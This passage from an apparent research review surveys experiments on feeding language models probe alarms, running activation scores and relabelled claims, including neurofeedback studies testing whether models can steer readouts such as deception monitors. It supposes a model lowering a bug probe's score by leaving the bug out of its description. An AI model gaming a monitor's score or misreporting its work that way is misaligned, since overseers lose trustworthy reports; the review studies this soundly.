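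With perfect alarms, $h = 1$ and $f = 0$ in the formula, so a gain of 1 point means that the 3B model fixed about 2.5 per cent of its errors and the 7B model about 3 per cent. Reviewing every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points, so the models must also have changed about 6 or 7 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones. These figures are rough, because the published accuracies are rounded and may rest on as few as a couple of hundred problems, where 1 point is only two answers.

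This hardly tested the effect of telling the model that its answer is wrong, though, because the message never includes that information. Even with perfect alarms, the model received the same request it would have received for a correct solution. The program used the alarms only to decide when to send it.

### Flagged counts

The largest gains were in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) asked four such models how many objects were in an image. The main images were simple drawings of one to nine shapes, in four sets of 1,170, with a fifth of each set held back for testing. The standard message repeated the model's previous answer, followed by "That's definitely wrong. The correct count should be:".

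With a different message, InternVL2-1B's accuracy on drawings with one colour and mixed shapes rose by 16.24 points, from 22.65 to 38.89 per cent (53 to 91 correct answers out of 234). The message began "I made an error in my previous count", added that the number of objects seemed to be different, and ended "I'll recount carefully, step by step:". The experimenters changed only the text given to the model, not its activations. In a separate steering test, they did alter activations, but they chose the direction using the true count, which an engineer wouldn't have.

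El-Shangiti and colleagues also sent the same message about every image, and about a random selection of as many images as the probe had flagged. These controls make the study more informative than the other two. The table shows three of the largest gains. The first column uses the "I made an error" message and averages over four kinds of probe, which is why its gain is 16.67 points rather than 16.24. The other columns use the "definitely wrong" message.

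| Images with a second try | InternVL2-1B, one colour, mixed shapes | InternVL2-4B, mixed colours and shapes | Qwen3-VL-8B, one colour, mixed shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.65% | 34.62% | 66.95% |
| Random selection | 23.29% | 45.73% | 71.94% |
| Flagged by the probe | 39.32% | 50.21% | 77.49% |
| All | 27.35% | 50.85% | 77.49% |

The probe matters a great deal in the first column. Sending the message for every image gained InternVL2-1B only 4.7 points, because the model changed many of its right answers to wrong ones. Decoding was deterministic, so the model must have fixed the same errors that it fixed after an alarm, which adds at least 16.67 points. For the net gain to be only 4.7, it must also have lost at least 12 points by changing right answers. It started with only 22.65 points of right answers, so it changed more than half of them when the message wrongly stated that it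 had made an error.

In the other two columns, the probe did no better than a message about every image. The most striking case is Qwen3-VL-8B, which was right about two thirds of the time. "Definitely wrong" was therefore false for about two thirds of the images, yet accuracy still rose by 10.5 points. A model that changed its answer every time it got the message would have scored very badly. Qwen3-VL-8B evidently rechecked its answers, usually keeping the correct ones and sometimes fixing a mistake. The gain is mostly a format effect. Across all four models and five datasets, including one of real photographs, a "definitely wrong" message about every image matched or beat the probe in 8 of 20 comparisons.

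The probe does need fewer second tries, and it protects weak models from losing accuracy when they retry. It also beat a trigger based on entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its output probabilities. With the "I made an error" message, the entropy trigger lowered InternVL2-1B's accuracy on two of the four sets of drawings, whereas the probe raised it on all four.

The random selection is a kind of mismatched readout, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the message's content. Random alarms give second tries to different images than the probe's alarms do, so they change which answers might be revised as well as whether the message is true. A cleaner test would use the images the probe flagged and vary only the message, with "definitely wrong" in one condition and a neutral "please count again" in the other.

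### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement arises because a second try is easier on some tasks than on others. When the answer is a count from one to nine, ruling out the first answer leaves eight alternatives, so a blind guess would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. When told its answer was "definitely wrong", InternVL2-1B fixed between 8 and 17 per cent of its flagged errors, depending on the dataset and probe, which is about the rate expected from guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B fixed between 25 and 61 per cent, so it must have been recounting. In the 16.24-point case, InternVL2-1B fixed at least 21 per cent of its errors, which also beats a blind guess. With only two options, ruling out the wrong one leaves only the correct one, as *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) points out about its own retry baseline. In that baseline, telling small models that their previous answer was incorrect raised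 accuracy by only 2.45 per cent on average, even though some of the tasks had two options.

Competition problems offer no such shortcut, but Yuan and colleagues' models could also have solved more of them than they did. When the 3B model tried each problem three times from scratch, 59 per cent of attempts were right, and 73 per cent of problems were solved at least once. So when one attempt failed, there was about a one in three chance that at least one of the next two would succeed. For the 7B model, the chance was nearly one in two. Reviewing an existing solution fixed only about 3 per cent of errors. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model revises with the same flawed computation that produced the error, and seeing the old solution probably makes that worse. An alarm that made the model discard its solution and start again might have worked much better than one that asked for a review,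 but this would need testing.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) also finds that models are poor at revising without outside help. In its experiments, five language models and a group of people answered questions and then reconsidered their answers. On multiple-choice mathematics, the people improved from 83 to 88 per cent on average, while no model's score changed by more than about 1.5 points. When the models rated film reviews, all five got worse. Even with a perfect signal of which answers were wrong, some models corrected more answers than a random reshuffle would have, but others corrected fewer.

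The content of the feedback also affects how often a model repairs errors. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes tests on responses with planted errors, so every complaint was justified. Gemini-3-Flash repaired 81.7 per cent of the responses without feedback. A blunt reply such as "Wrong." raised this to 84.9 per cent, and a reply that pointed to the problem, such as "Are you sure about X?", raised it to 90.9 per cent. In one of the four groups of responses, however, the blunt reply lowered the repair rate by 5.2 percentage points. A probe for errors can supply only the blunt kind of reply.

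Some of the benefit of a blunt reply may not depend on its meaning. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often leave an error in their own output that they would correct in someone else's, a blind spot that averages 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error was enough to prompt corrections, though the word isn't a judgement of the answer and adding it requires no probe. Sun and colleagues' best message, "That step looks suspicious", might work in much the same way.

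However, the messages rank differently on different tasks. The first-person admission of error was the least successful message for sums, but gave the largest gains on three of the four sets of drawings. On the fourth, it gave a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 10 for "definitely wrong". Some of this variation may come from who appears to be speaking, but these studies didn't vary the speaker separately from the rest of the wording.

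Finally, an alarm can accurately detect an error in a model's working without predicting whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small open models chains of arithmetic in which an earlier result had a wrong value. A probe detected the corrupted chains with an AUROC above 0.98, but it was no better than chance at predicting whether the corruption would make the final answer wrong. The probe's alarm went off on 96 to 100 per cent of the corrupted chains, so using it was nearly the same as always asking for a recheck.

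According to the paper's abstract, telling the model to recheck made right answers wrong about as often as it corrected wrong ones, but according to the results section, it did neither. Either way, the net gain was close to zero. In the most successful method, the model sampled several versions of the next step and the probe selected the one whose activations looked least like an error, without any message being sent to the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four answers and made no right answers wrong, but that is too few cases to say much about how safe the method is.

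### Finding the faulty step

A warning would be more useful if it could locate the mistake. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a system that does this without reading activations, using an external checker that tests each mathematical claim as the model writes it. When a claim fails, the system discards everything after that step and adds a short correction in the model's own voice, from which the model continues. The correction identifies the failed claim and the inconsistency but doesn't give the right answer. It still gives the model more information than a probe's output would, and discarding the later text removes the false conclusions that followed from the mistake, so the model doesn't have to work around them.

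Sun and colleagues could link their error warning to a particular step only because the model wrote each step as an equation, which showed where to apply the probe. When the model reasoned in ordinary sentences, the best error detector's accuracy fell to 72 per cent on a balanced test set, even though another model had located the numbers for it.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tried to find the faulty step in much longer solutions. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. For each wrong solution, they returned to various points in the reasoning, sampled several new continuations from each and recorded how many reached the right answer. They counted a solution as lost from the first point where the success rate was 10 per cent or lower and remained so at every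 later point.

The wrong solutions fall into three groups. In the largest, the model had almost no chance even at the start, so another try would rarely help. In the second, the solution was recoverable until one particular step. The rest were near misses that remained recoverable to the end. Fewer than half of the wrong solutions were recoverable at the start, which roughly limits how many any "try again" message could fix on these problems.

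At the 8B scale, a probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right missed 47 per cent of the near misses and 81 per cent of the solutions that one step had ruined. This bias towards catching near misses is partly useful for feedback, since a simple second try is most likely to work on them. But a precise warning would be most valuable for the solutions ruined by one step. A second probe, trained differently, ranked the two groups in the opposite order from the same activations, so the model alone doesn't determine the bias.

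Locating the bad step was harder still. Bad steps typically come 70 to 75 per cent of the way through a solution, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that used only the solution's length. They counted a guess as correct if it was within two steps of the bad one. A probe trained for this task did not beat the length rule in any of 10 runs on 2,289 solutions from the 4B model. Averaging several probes did beat it in one of two configurations, so the activations may contain some information about location. The labels were also noisy, because they depended on only a few continuations at each point.

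Searching with sampled continuations worked better, finding the step to within two places in 80.4 per cent of cases, although the same samples had supplied the labels. The search also needs the correct answer to score the continuations, so it can't guide a model through a problem whose answer is unknown, though it can produce training data for a future probe.

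## Experiments that show the model a running score of its own activations

The alarms were written messages that the model's answer was wrong, so the model could react to the wording whether or not the verdict was true. A score alone gives it much less to react to. Suppose the monitoring script returned only the probe's score after each of Claude's descriptions of the buggy program, perhaps 90, then 74, then 81. Claude would have to work out from the sequence what raises or lowers the score.

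In neurofeedback, a scanner or electrodes record a person's brain activity, and a computer turns it into a score that the person sees, for example, as the size of a circle. The person tries to make the circle grow, often without knowing what its size measures, and over many attempts can learn to change the underlying brain activity.

The version for language models follows the same steps. The model writes a sentence, a program computes a score from the model's activations on that sentence, the next message shows the model the score, and the model tries again. The model's weights don't change, so anything it learns must come from the conversation.

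If the score moves as requested, the model may have learned from the conversation which sentences score well, as any reader could, or it may have used privileged access, meaning that it detected its own internal state and changed it. Much of the work on neurofeedback has tried to distinguish these two explanations.

### Labels computed from activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, brought neurofeedback to language models. They took short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, recorded a model's activations on each one and turned them into a label:

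$$a = w \cdot \bar{h}, \qquad y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation over the sentence, $w$ is a chosen direction and $\theta$ is the median, so about half the sentences get each label. In some tests, $w$ came from a probe for morality. In others it was a principal component, one of a set of directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. A principal component needn't correspond to any named concept.

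The model then received up to 256 sentences with their labels. The prompt described each label as "the score of the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence". In a prediction task, the model had to give the label of a new sentence. In a writing task, it had to produce a new sentence that matched a requested label. In a stricter version of the writing task, the experimenters requested a label but supplied the sentence themselves, so the model could respond to the request only through its activations.

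Llama-3.1-8B predicted labels more accurately as the number of examples grew. It was most accurate on the morality direction, and more accurate on high-ranking principal components than on low-ranking ones. It was still much less accurate than a linear classifier with direct access to its activations. In the writing task, its activations moved in the requested direction, again most strongly for morality. Llama-3.1-70B sometimes moved its own activations beyond the range that ordinary sentences produced. When the experimenters supplied the sentence, the shift was much smaller but still present.

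Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and control a small part of their activations, but one of their results fits that conclusion badly. Prompts with labels for a high-ranking component usually shifted that component less than prompts with labels for other directions, although the other labels could either raise or lower it. If the model were controlling the direction the labels described, the matching labels should have worked best.

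The procedure also gave the model no running score. It showed the model all the labels first, then allowed one attempt without reporting the score of the model's own sentence.

### What the text gives away

*In-Context Neurofeedback* raises a more basic objection, that the model can succeed without any information about its activations. Suppose the sentences labelled 1 are about helping people and those labelled 0 are about cheating. Anyone who reads the list can write another sentence about helping people. The model's activations on it will resemble its activations on the sentences labelled 1, because the sentences have similar meanings.

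The objection also applies to sentences that the experimenters supplied. After reading the examples and the request, a model may prepare to write something kind, and traces of that preparation could remain in its activations while it processes the supplied sentence. The model would then still only be continuing a pattern from the examples, even though the supplied sentence is independent of the request.

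Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, May 2026) measured how much the text alone reveals about the labels. For the morality direction, they shuffled the moral labels among the sentences before fitting the probe. The resulting direction had nothing to do with morality, but the labels derived from it still came from the model's activations, so a model able to inspect those activations could in principle have predicted the labels perfectly. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. A larger Llama and a Qwen model gave similar results.

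Principal components needed a different test because their labels don't come from a human concept that an experimenter could shuffle. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on the input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. Averaged over a sentence, these embeddings record roughly which words it contains but not their order. With the same number of examples, the probes predicted the labels for the first principal component at least as well as the model did, and results for other components were similar.

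The same weakness affects labels that seem much more private. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly a model's activations favoured a fact it had learned (the capital of France is Paris) over a contradictory claim in the prompt (the capital is Rome). They sorted the results into three levels and asked the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues trained a probe to predict it from only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome", without the prompt that created the conflict. For the learned fact, the probe was right 57 per cent of the time for Gemma-3-27B and 50 per cent for Llama-3-70B, compared with 48 and 46 per cent for the models themselves. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probe relied on something as simple as how common the names are.

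The embedding results are the stronger part of this critique. They show that a model could have predicted the labels without inspecting its activations, though not that it did so. The result with shuffled labels is harder to interpret, because a probe fitted to arbitrary labels may well produce a direction along which the activations vary little, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models do poorly on such directions. The model might therefore have failed on this direction even if it could detect others.

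Singh and colleagues add that privileged access would not be enough to show introspection in a strong sense. A model uses its activations for everything it does, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody takes this to mean that it is examining its own representation of sentiment.

### Scores for a sentence that never changes

To stop the text from giving the answer away, the experimenters behind *In-Context Neurofeedback* told the model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score. They computed the score from a probe's estimate $p$ that the sentence was, for example, positive in sentiment. Some sessions rewarded positive activations and others rewarded negative ones:

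$$s_1 = \lfloor 100p \rfloor, \qquad s_0 = 100 - s_1$$

In another set of sessions, the model saw random whole numbers from 0 to 100. The tests covered five layers in each of two Llama and two Qwen3 models, with about 250 fixed sentences each for sentiment, morality and truth.

A model that can control its activations should make them more positive when it is shown $s_1$ and more negative when it is shown $s_0$. At the middle layer, the activations for sentiment became more positive with $s_1$, with $s_0$ and with random scores. Something about repeating a sentence and receiving numbers evidently made them more positive. If the experiment had tested only $s_1$, the rise would have looked like successful control.

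The main comparison was therefore between $s_1$ and $s_0$ at the final turn. Half of the 120 tests used the probe's output, and the other half used the model's own judgement of the sentence, such as "positive" or "negative". In 45 tests, the difference was statistically significant in the right direction. The correction for multiple tests allows for only about two false positives among 45, so chance can't explain that many. But the differences were all smaller than half a standard deviation, and the significant results were unevenly spread across models, with 19 in the 30 tests of Qwen3-8B and only 6 in the 30 tests of Qwen3-32B.

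These tests counted only movement in the direction the model had been told to move the activations. In at least 11 of the 60 tests on probe output, the published p-value is above 0.99, which means the output moved the opposite way by an amount that chance would rarely produce. Real scores did affect the activations, but often not in the instructed direction.

Some of the apparent successes could also be reactions to praise. As the activations drift towards positive sentiment, $s_1$ rises and $s_0$ falls, so the model sees higher numbers in the sessions that reward positivity. A high score might itself make the activations more positive, as "well done" might, and the experiment can't distinguish this effect from control. The effect would help explain why sentiment produced 24 of the 45 significant results and truth only 8.

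An earlier abstract of *In-Context Neurofeedback*, published for the ICML machine learning conference, states that the models "do not demonstrate control". The later version changes this to "reliable control", which fits the 45 significant results better.

### A second model writes the sentences

Fixing the sentence removes the clues in the text, but it doesn't show how models succeed when they are free to write. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested models both with fixed sentences and with free writing in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They considered three ways a model might move its score: learning from the conversation which sentences do well, choosing sentences by consulting its own activations, or changing how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it.

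Scores based on sentiment or morality would be easy to guess, so most of the 42 readouts in this study have no obvious connection to a sentence's meaning.

| Kind of readout | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Concept probes | 6 | Sentiment, morality or truth |
| Principal component bands | 12 | Alignment with a random direction built from components ranked 20 to 3,000 |
| Encoder residuals | 12 | Alignment with a direction in the part of the activations that a separate text-encoding model can't predict from the words |
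| Trajectory shape | 12 | How sharply or abruptly the activations change from token to token |

The readouts share one scale. An ordinary sentence typically scores 50, and the middle 98 per cent of ordinary sentences span 100 points.

In the free-writing experiment, the writer had to push the score as high or as low as possible over 20 turns, using sentences of 10 to 20 words. In one session, Qwen3.5-27B tried to raise its score on a principal component band. The opening sentence, about subcontractors, scored 61. Qwen followed it with a sentence about an ancient library full of secrets, which scored 78, and then one about a mysterious glowing artifact, which scored 21. The last two sentences have similar themes, so theme would have been little help in working out what raised the score.

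Baldelli and colleagues tested every pairing of five models as writer and subject, including each model with itself. The writer produced the sentences, and the subject supplied the activations for the score. The subject processed the whole conversation, including the instructions and earlier scores, as though it had written the sentences. If a model uses its own activations to choose sentences, it should have an advantage over an outside writer, which sees the same conversation but has no access to those activations.

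Every session also had a copy in which the scores were random numbers from 0 to 100. With every pairing, readout, instruction and opening sentence, this came to 168,000 sessions. The effect of real scores is the average difference between a readout in the real session and the same readout in its random copy:

$$\tau = \text{average of } \big( y_{\text{real}} - y_{\text{random}} \big)$$

The random copies rule out several explanations unrelated to the scores' content. Readouts drift as a conversation gets longer, and a model's style may change because it was told to aim high or because it received any score at all. These effects also occur in the random sessions, so the subtraction removes them. The remaining effect is closer to a pure content effect, since the two kinds of session differ mainly in whether the numbers are related to the sentences.

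The sessions also differ in a way that is harder to remove. Real scores tend to resemble one another from one turn to the next, while random scores jump about, and a model might react to that steadiness. Baldelli and colleagues therefore also compared sessions that asked for high scores with sessions that asked for low ones:

$$\tau_{\max} - \tau_{\min}$$

If steady scores raised a readout by 3 points under both instructions, the increase would cancel out when the two are compared. But Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that steadiness affected the two kinds of session differently, in which case some of its effect would remain in the comparison.

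Studies of people often use a different control, in which the subject sees scores recorded from someone else. These scores are equivalent to a mismatched readout because they have a realistic pattern but come from another brain. Baldelli and colleagues considered replaying scores from a session with another sentence, but decided that any choice of sentence would be arbitrary.

When the models wrote freely, Gemma-4-31B had moved its scores 24 points in the requested direction by turn 20, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its scores 11 points. The shifts for GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B were within one point of zero. So two of the five models learned something useful from a series of numbers alone, even though most of the readouts were chosen to be hard to guess.

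But Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores by similar amounts. To check whether either had an extra advantage when writing for itself, Baldelli and colleagues fitted a simple model to the 20 pairings in which writer and subject differed:

$$\text{effect} \approx m + a_W + b_S$$

Here $m$ is the average effect, $a_W$ is how much better or worse than average a writer is, and $b_S$ is how much more or less than average a subject's scores move. As an invented example, suppose the average effect is 5 points, and one model is 8 points above average as a writer and 3 points above average as a subject. When it writes for itself, the predicted effect is 5 + 8 + 3 = 16 points. An actual effect of 16 would give no sign that access to its own activations helped, whereas an effect of 22 would leave 6 points unexplained.

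None of the five models beat its prediction by a statistically significant amount, so the models did not show privileged access when compared with a competent outsider. The test assumes that the effects of a writer's skill and a subject's responsiveness add together, and it could have missed a small advantage.

The weak writers, Mistral and OLMo, couldn't move any subject's scores, including Gemma's and Qwen's. If Gemma had raised its scores by processing sentences differently, those scores should have risen whichever model was writing, since Gemma as subject saw the same instructions and scores. So at least part of Gemma's 24 points came from learning which sentences score well. Gemma used the content of the readout to choose its text, but this doesn't show that it could inspect or control the state that the readout measured.

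### The same sentence thirty times

When a model writes freely, a large effect of word choice could still hide a small amount of real control. In a second experiment, Baldelli and colleagues inserted a fixed sentence as the model's reply on each of 30 turns, so the model generated no text and could move its score only by processing the same words differently. They used the same 42 readouts, 40 sentences and ten models.

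Three of the ten models did so. By the last turn, Qwen3.5-27B showed a gap of 1.8 points between sessions that asked for high scores and sessions that asked for low ones. Qwen3.6-27B had a gap of 1.1 points, and Gemma-4-31B one of only 0.4. For the other seven models, the gap stayed within 0.2 points of zero.

These figures combine movement in both directions, while the free-writing figures of 24 and 11 cover only one. Per direction, Qwen3.5-27B moved its scores by about 0.9 points with a fixed sentence, compared with 11 when it wrote freely, and Gemma moved its scores by about 0.2, compared with 24. Nearly all of the movement in the first experiment therefore depended on the writer's choice of sentences.

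The small effects are probably real for the two Qwen models. They appeared within the first few turns and persisted, and they were concentrated about two thirds of the way through the layers, with almost no effect a third of the way through. A reaction to praise is a less plausible explanation here than in the earlier study, because most of the readouts are unrelated to sentiment. It is still possible, because a high score is good news under one instruction and bad news under the other, and the resulting difference in activations could happen to affect several readouts.

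This only partly disagrees with *In-Context Neurofeedback*, which also found scattered small effects. Both studies tested Qwen3-32B and found little or no control. The two models with the clearest effects are newer members of the same family, so the ability may be growing, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

Baldelli and colleagues describe the result as control of activations and make no claim about introspection. They don't know how a number in the conversation changes the model's processing of a sentence several tokens later. To find out, experimenters would have to alter the activations in between and see whether the effect disappears. In further trials with monitors for deception and other safety-relevant concepts, no model reliably lowered a monitor's score.

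### Why an explanation of the score rarely helped

A model might fail because it hasn't been told what the score means. *In-Context Neurofeedback* repeated its tests with an explanation in the prompt that a trained probe computed the score from the model's activations. The explanation didn't help, as the number of significant results fell from 45 to 38. However, it was rather thin, since it left out whether the probe measured sentiment, morality or truth.

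Baldelli and colleagues described the score more fully in half of their sessions. For the concept probes, the prompt named the concept. For another readout, it described the score as alignment with "a fixed direction lying among principal components 200 to 1000". With the sentence fixed, these descriptions made no difference to the two Qwen models. Gemma showed a much smaller effect, which was visible at the last turn only when the prompt included the description.

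Most of the descriptions were accurate but gave the model nothing to act on. Being told that a score depends on components 200 to 1,000 doesn't help a model find a sentence that would raise it, let alone process a given sentence differently. Similarly, a person in a scanner who learned which brain region controlled the circle would still not know what to think about. The scores themselves are more useful when the model can write, because they rank sentences it has already tried.

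Models do better when the instruction names something they can think about. In a study that Baldelli and colleagues cite, Kowalski and colleagues asked models to copy one sentence while thinking about an unrelated concept. In almost every model, the concept became more detectable in the activations. When told not to think about the concept, the models reduced it only to the level it would have had without being mentioned. Activations can therefore change while a model copies a fixed sentence, and the difficulty seems to be in turning a number into the right change.

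People in neurofeedback experiments also have much longer to practise. Ji-An and colleagues point out that these experiments often run for hours or days, long enough for connections between neurons to change, whereas a language model with fixed weights gets a few dozen turns. Failure within one conversation is therefore weak evidence about what a model could learn if its weights were trained on the same scores.

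Using a running score to correct answers is risky because word choice alone can change the score. If Claude saw the bug probe's score after each description and had to lower it, it might mention the faulty loop, if acknowledging the bug lowered the score. But it might equally find that vague descriptions score lower, and leave the bug out. All of these experiments made the score itself the goal, and none measured whether the model's answers became more accurate.

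## Experiments that change the wording, source or truth of a report

The most direct test would give a model true, mismatched and contradicting readouts of its own activations. A limited search found no published experiment that does this with a J-lens, NLA or SAE. Shen's study of medical trials comes closest, but its readouts came from a different model.

The evidence is indirect because the direct test is missing. Several experiments have changed the apparent source or truth of a message, but none used an interpretability readout. Their results suggest how a model might treat a readout, but they can't establish whether a true one would improve its answers.

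### The same claim from a different source

Suppose Claude's reasoning about the buggy program contains the false claim that the loop runs ten times. An engineer could repeat that claim word for word in a user's message or as a tool's output, then ask Claude to check its work. This would give Claude no new information about the program, but Claude might be more willing to reject the claim if it seemed to come from somebody else.

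Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested this on arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles. They inserted a false step, such as "5 × 16 = 96", among a model's thoughts and let the model continue for two turns. They kept only problems on which the model failed to correct the step, with 30 for each combination of model and task. Then they asked the model to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result.

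In the baseline condition, the false claim appeared only among the model's thoughts. In the other conditions, the prompt also contained an identical copy of the claim from an apparently external source. The table shows how often two models named and rejected the false claim, and how often they reached the right final answer.

| Apparent source of the second copy | Qwen2.5-72B: error named | Qwen2.5-72B: final answer right | Llama-3.3-70B: error named | Llama-3.3-70B: final answer right |
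|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second copy | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| User | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| User, beginning with "Wait" | 40.0% | 80.0% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| Calculator | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| System memory | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

When the copy appeared as an entry in the system's memory, Qwen named the error in 70 per cent of the problems, 53.3 points above the baseline. The claim was identical in every condition, so the format caused the increase. Repetition explains little of it, because a second copy among the model's own thoughts raised the rate only to 23.3 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" to a user's message did not raise the rate here, although it had prompted corrections in *Self-Correction Bench*.

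A claim repeated by the user may still convey something that the same claim repeated in the model's thoughts does not. When a user repeats one line of a solution and then asks for an audit, a model would naturally infer that something is wrong with that line. Chen and colleagues repeated only false claims, so this inference was always correct, and their results don't show how often a model would wrongly reject a correct claim. An engineer would need to know that before using the method, since a model that rejected right and wrong steps equally often could easily lose accuracy.

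"Correction" is also defined narrowly in this study: the 70 per cent figure covers only responses that explicitly named the false claim as wrong, as judged by a Qwen model. Qwen's final accuracy hardly changed. It was 76.7 per cent without a second copy, usually because Qwen silently recalculated the step, and 80.0 per cent with the memory label. None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant for either model. Llama named the most errors with the memory label but also had its lowest final accuracy there, although the drop of 13.3 points is only four problems out of 30.

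The gains in naming errors did extend to other models. At least one external source produced a significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 53.3 to 93.3 per cent on arithmetic. The two exceptions had high baselines and so had less room to improve. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, named the error in all 57 trials, including those with no second copy. The effect may therefore be smaller in newer models that have learned to check their own reasoning.

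Chen and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the role a message has in the conversation, such as user, tool or system. Their controls suggest that the wording of the label matters at least as much. When they kept the system role but replaced "memory" with the nonsense word "xqzy", Qwen named the error 30.0 per cent of the time. It did so 33.3 per cent of the time with plain brackets and 40.0 per cent with a tag that had no meaning and no role. The label "retrieved" gave 63.3 per cent and "note" gave 50.0. A system role with a meaningless label therefore did no better than plain brackets, and most of the remaining gain came from the word "memory".

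The memory label's advantage also depended on the wording of the audit request. It ranged from 6.7 to 53.3 points over five versions, and the wording used in the main experiment produced the largest figure. Vague warnings lowered the rate of named errors, which was 16.7 per cent with the ordinary request. "Previous thoughts may contain errors" reduced it to 3.3 per cent, and a warning that the arithmetic might be wrong reduced it to zero. After these warnings, Qwen generally recalculated the answer without mentioning the false step. A probe's alarm is similarly vague, so an engineer who wants the model to record its errors may need to point to a particular claim.

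### A tool that did nothing

Wording can also change what a model reports about itself. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to submit data to a system that rejected every submission, each time for a new reason. With every tool call, each model also had to rate how aversive its current state was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider treats these ratings only as outputs and does not claim that the models feel anything.

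In half of the main runs, the models could call a reset tool. Its description said it "clears internal caches" and recommended it to a model that noticed "elevated processing strain". The tool only returned a message that the system was back to baseline, and the task remained impossible. In the other half, they had a tool that reported all services were running normally.

Szeider compared the rating a model gave with each tool call to the rating it gave on the next call. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after a model used the reset tool. Part of that drop might follow the use of any tool. The additional drop was 0.87 points in an analysis that adjusted for the status tool's effect. The table gives the average change for each model, including in versions of the experiment that changed only the tool's description or only its reply.

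| Model | Reset tool | Status tool | Reset description, neutral reply | Neutral description, reset reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.49 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.14 | −0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.65 | −1.61 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.59 | −0.63 |

Szeider concludes that the description is the main cause. This is clearest for Grok, but for Gemini the reply alone worked equally well. The "neutral" description also offered the model "a fresh start", so it wasn't entirely neutral. The description was in the prompt both before and after the model used the tool, so it can't by itself explain a drop between the two ratings. The models must also have reacted to calling the tool or receiving its reply.

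When models call the reset tool may account for some of the drop. If a model calls it when its rating is unusually high, the next rating will tend to be lower whatever the tool does. Szeider answers that the models also chose when to call the status tool, which produced much smaller drops. But only the reset tool's description included an instruction to use it when they noticed strain, so the status tool is an imperfect control. Triggering both tools at random times would remove the problem.

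A simpler objection is that the models were just following instructions. The tool description implies that a model should feel better after a reset, so the model gives a lower rating. Szeider replies that this would confirm the concern, because a rating that merely completes the story in a tool description doesn't measure the model's state. Szeider also tested the objection in 40 further runs, in which a system prompt told the models that the language about strain and baselines was cosmetic and that their ratings should depend only on whether submissions were succeeding.

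Gemini's ratings still fell by an estimated 2.41 points after the reset tool, and Grok's fell by 1.12. Gemini's figure is probably too high, because the analysis gave little weight to one long run with almost no effect, and the plain average over uses was 1.71. Claude Opus 4.5 responded to the warning by never using the reset tool, and GPT-5.1 used it only 16 times, too few for a reliable estimate. So the second reply depends on only two of the four models. The explicit instruction didn't cancel the effect in Gemini or Grok, which is evidence against simple obedience, though a model might still give more weight to the tool description than to the warning.

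The ratings could also have been accurate. A sugar pill can reduce pain, so a patient who reports less pain after taking one may be telling the truth. Likewise, the reset tool might have changed the models' activations, and the lower ratings might have reflected that change. Szeider recorded only outputs and so could not distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, the ratings were poor evidence of progress, because they changed while the task did not.

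The same problem would arise if an engineer told Claude that a monitor had found and cleared an error. Claude might report more confidence in its description of the program, whether or not the description had improved. An experiment on feedback therefore has to score the answers rather than rely on the model's assessment of whether the feedback helped.

### Examples from another state

A model that is shown several earlier readouts before interpreting a new one could copy those examples, even when they describe a different state. *In-Context Neurofeedback* raised a similar concern about examples with numerical labels. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), an anonymous submission to a philosophy workshop at ICML, tests for this copying with written reports.

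The experimenters used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and built steering directions for joy, anger, fear and calm. They steered a model with each direction and recorded its answers to variations on "How do you feel right now?" They then removed the steering and asked the model to predict what it would answer under, for example, joy steering. The prompt also included four example answers that the model had given under anger steering, without identifying them as such.

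The main measure compares the words in the model's prediction $R$ with the words in its actual answers under the two kinds of steering:

$$\Delta_\sigma = S(R, Y_\sigma) - S(R, Y_\tau)$$

Here $Y_\tau$ is the answer under the steering named in the question (joy), $Y_\sigma$ is the answer under the wrong steering (anger), and $S$ is the overlap in content words, from 0 to 1. A positive result means the prediction was closer to the anger answer than to the joy answer. The experimenters call this source pull.

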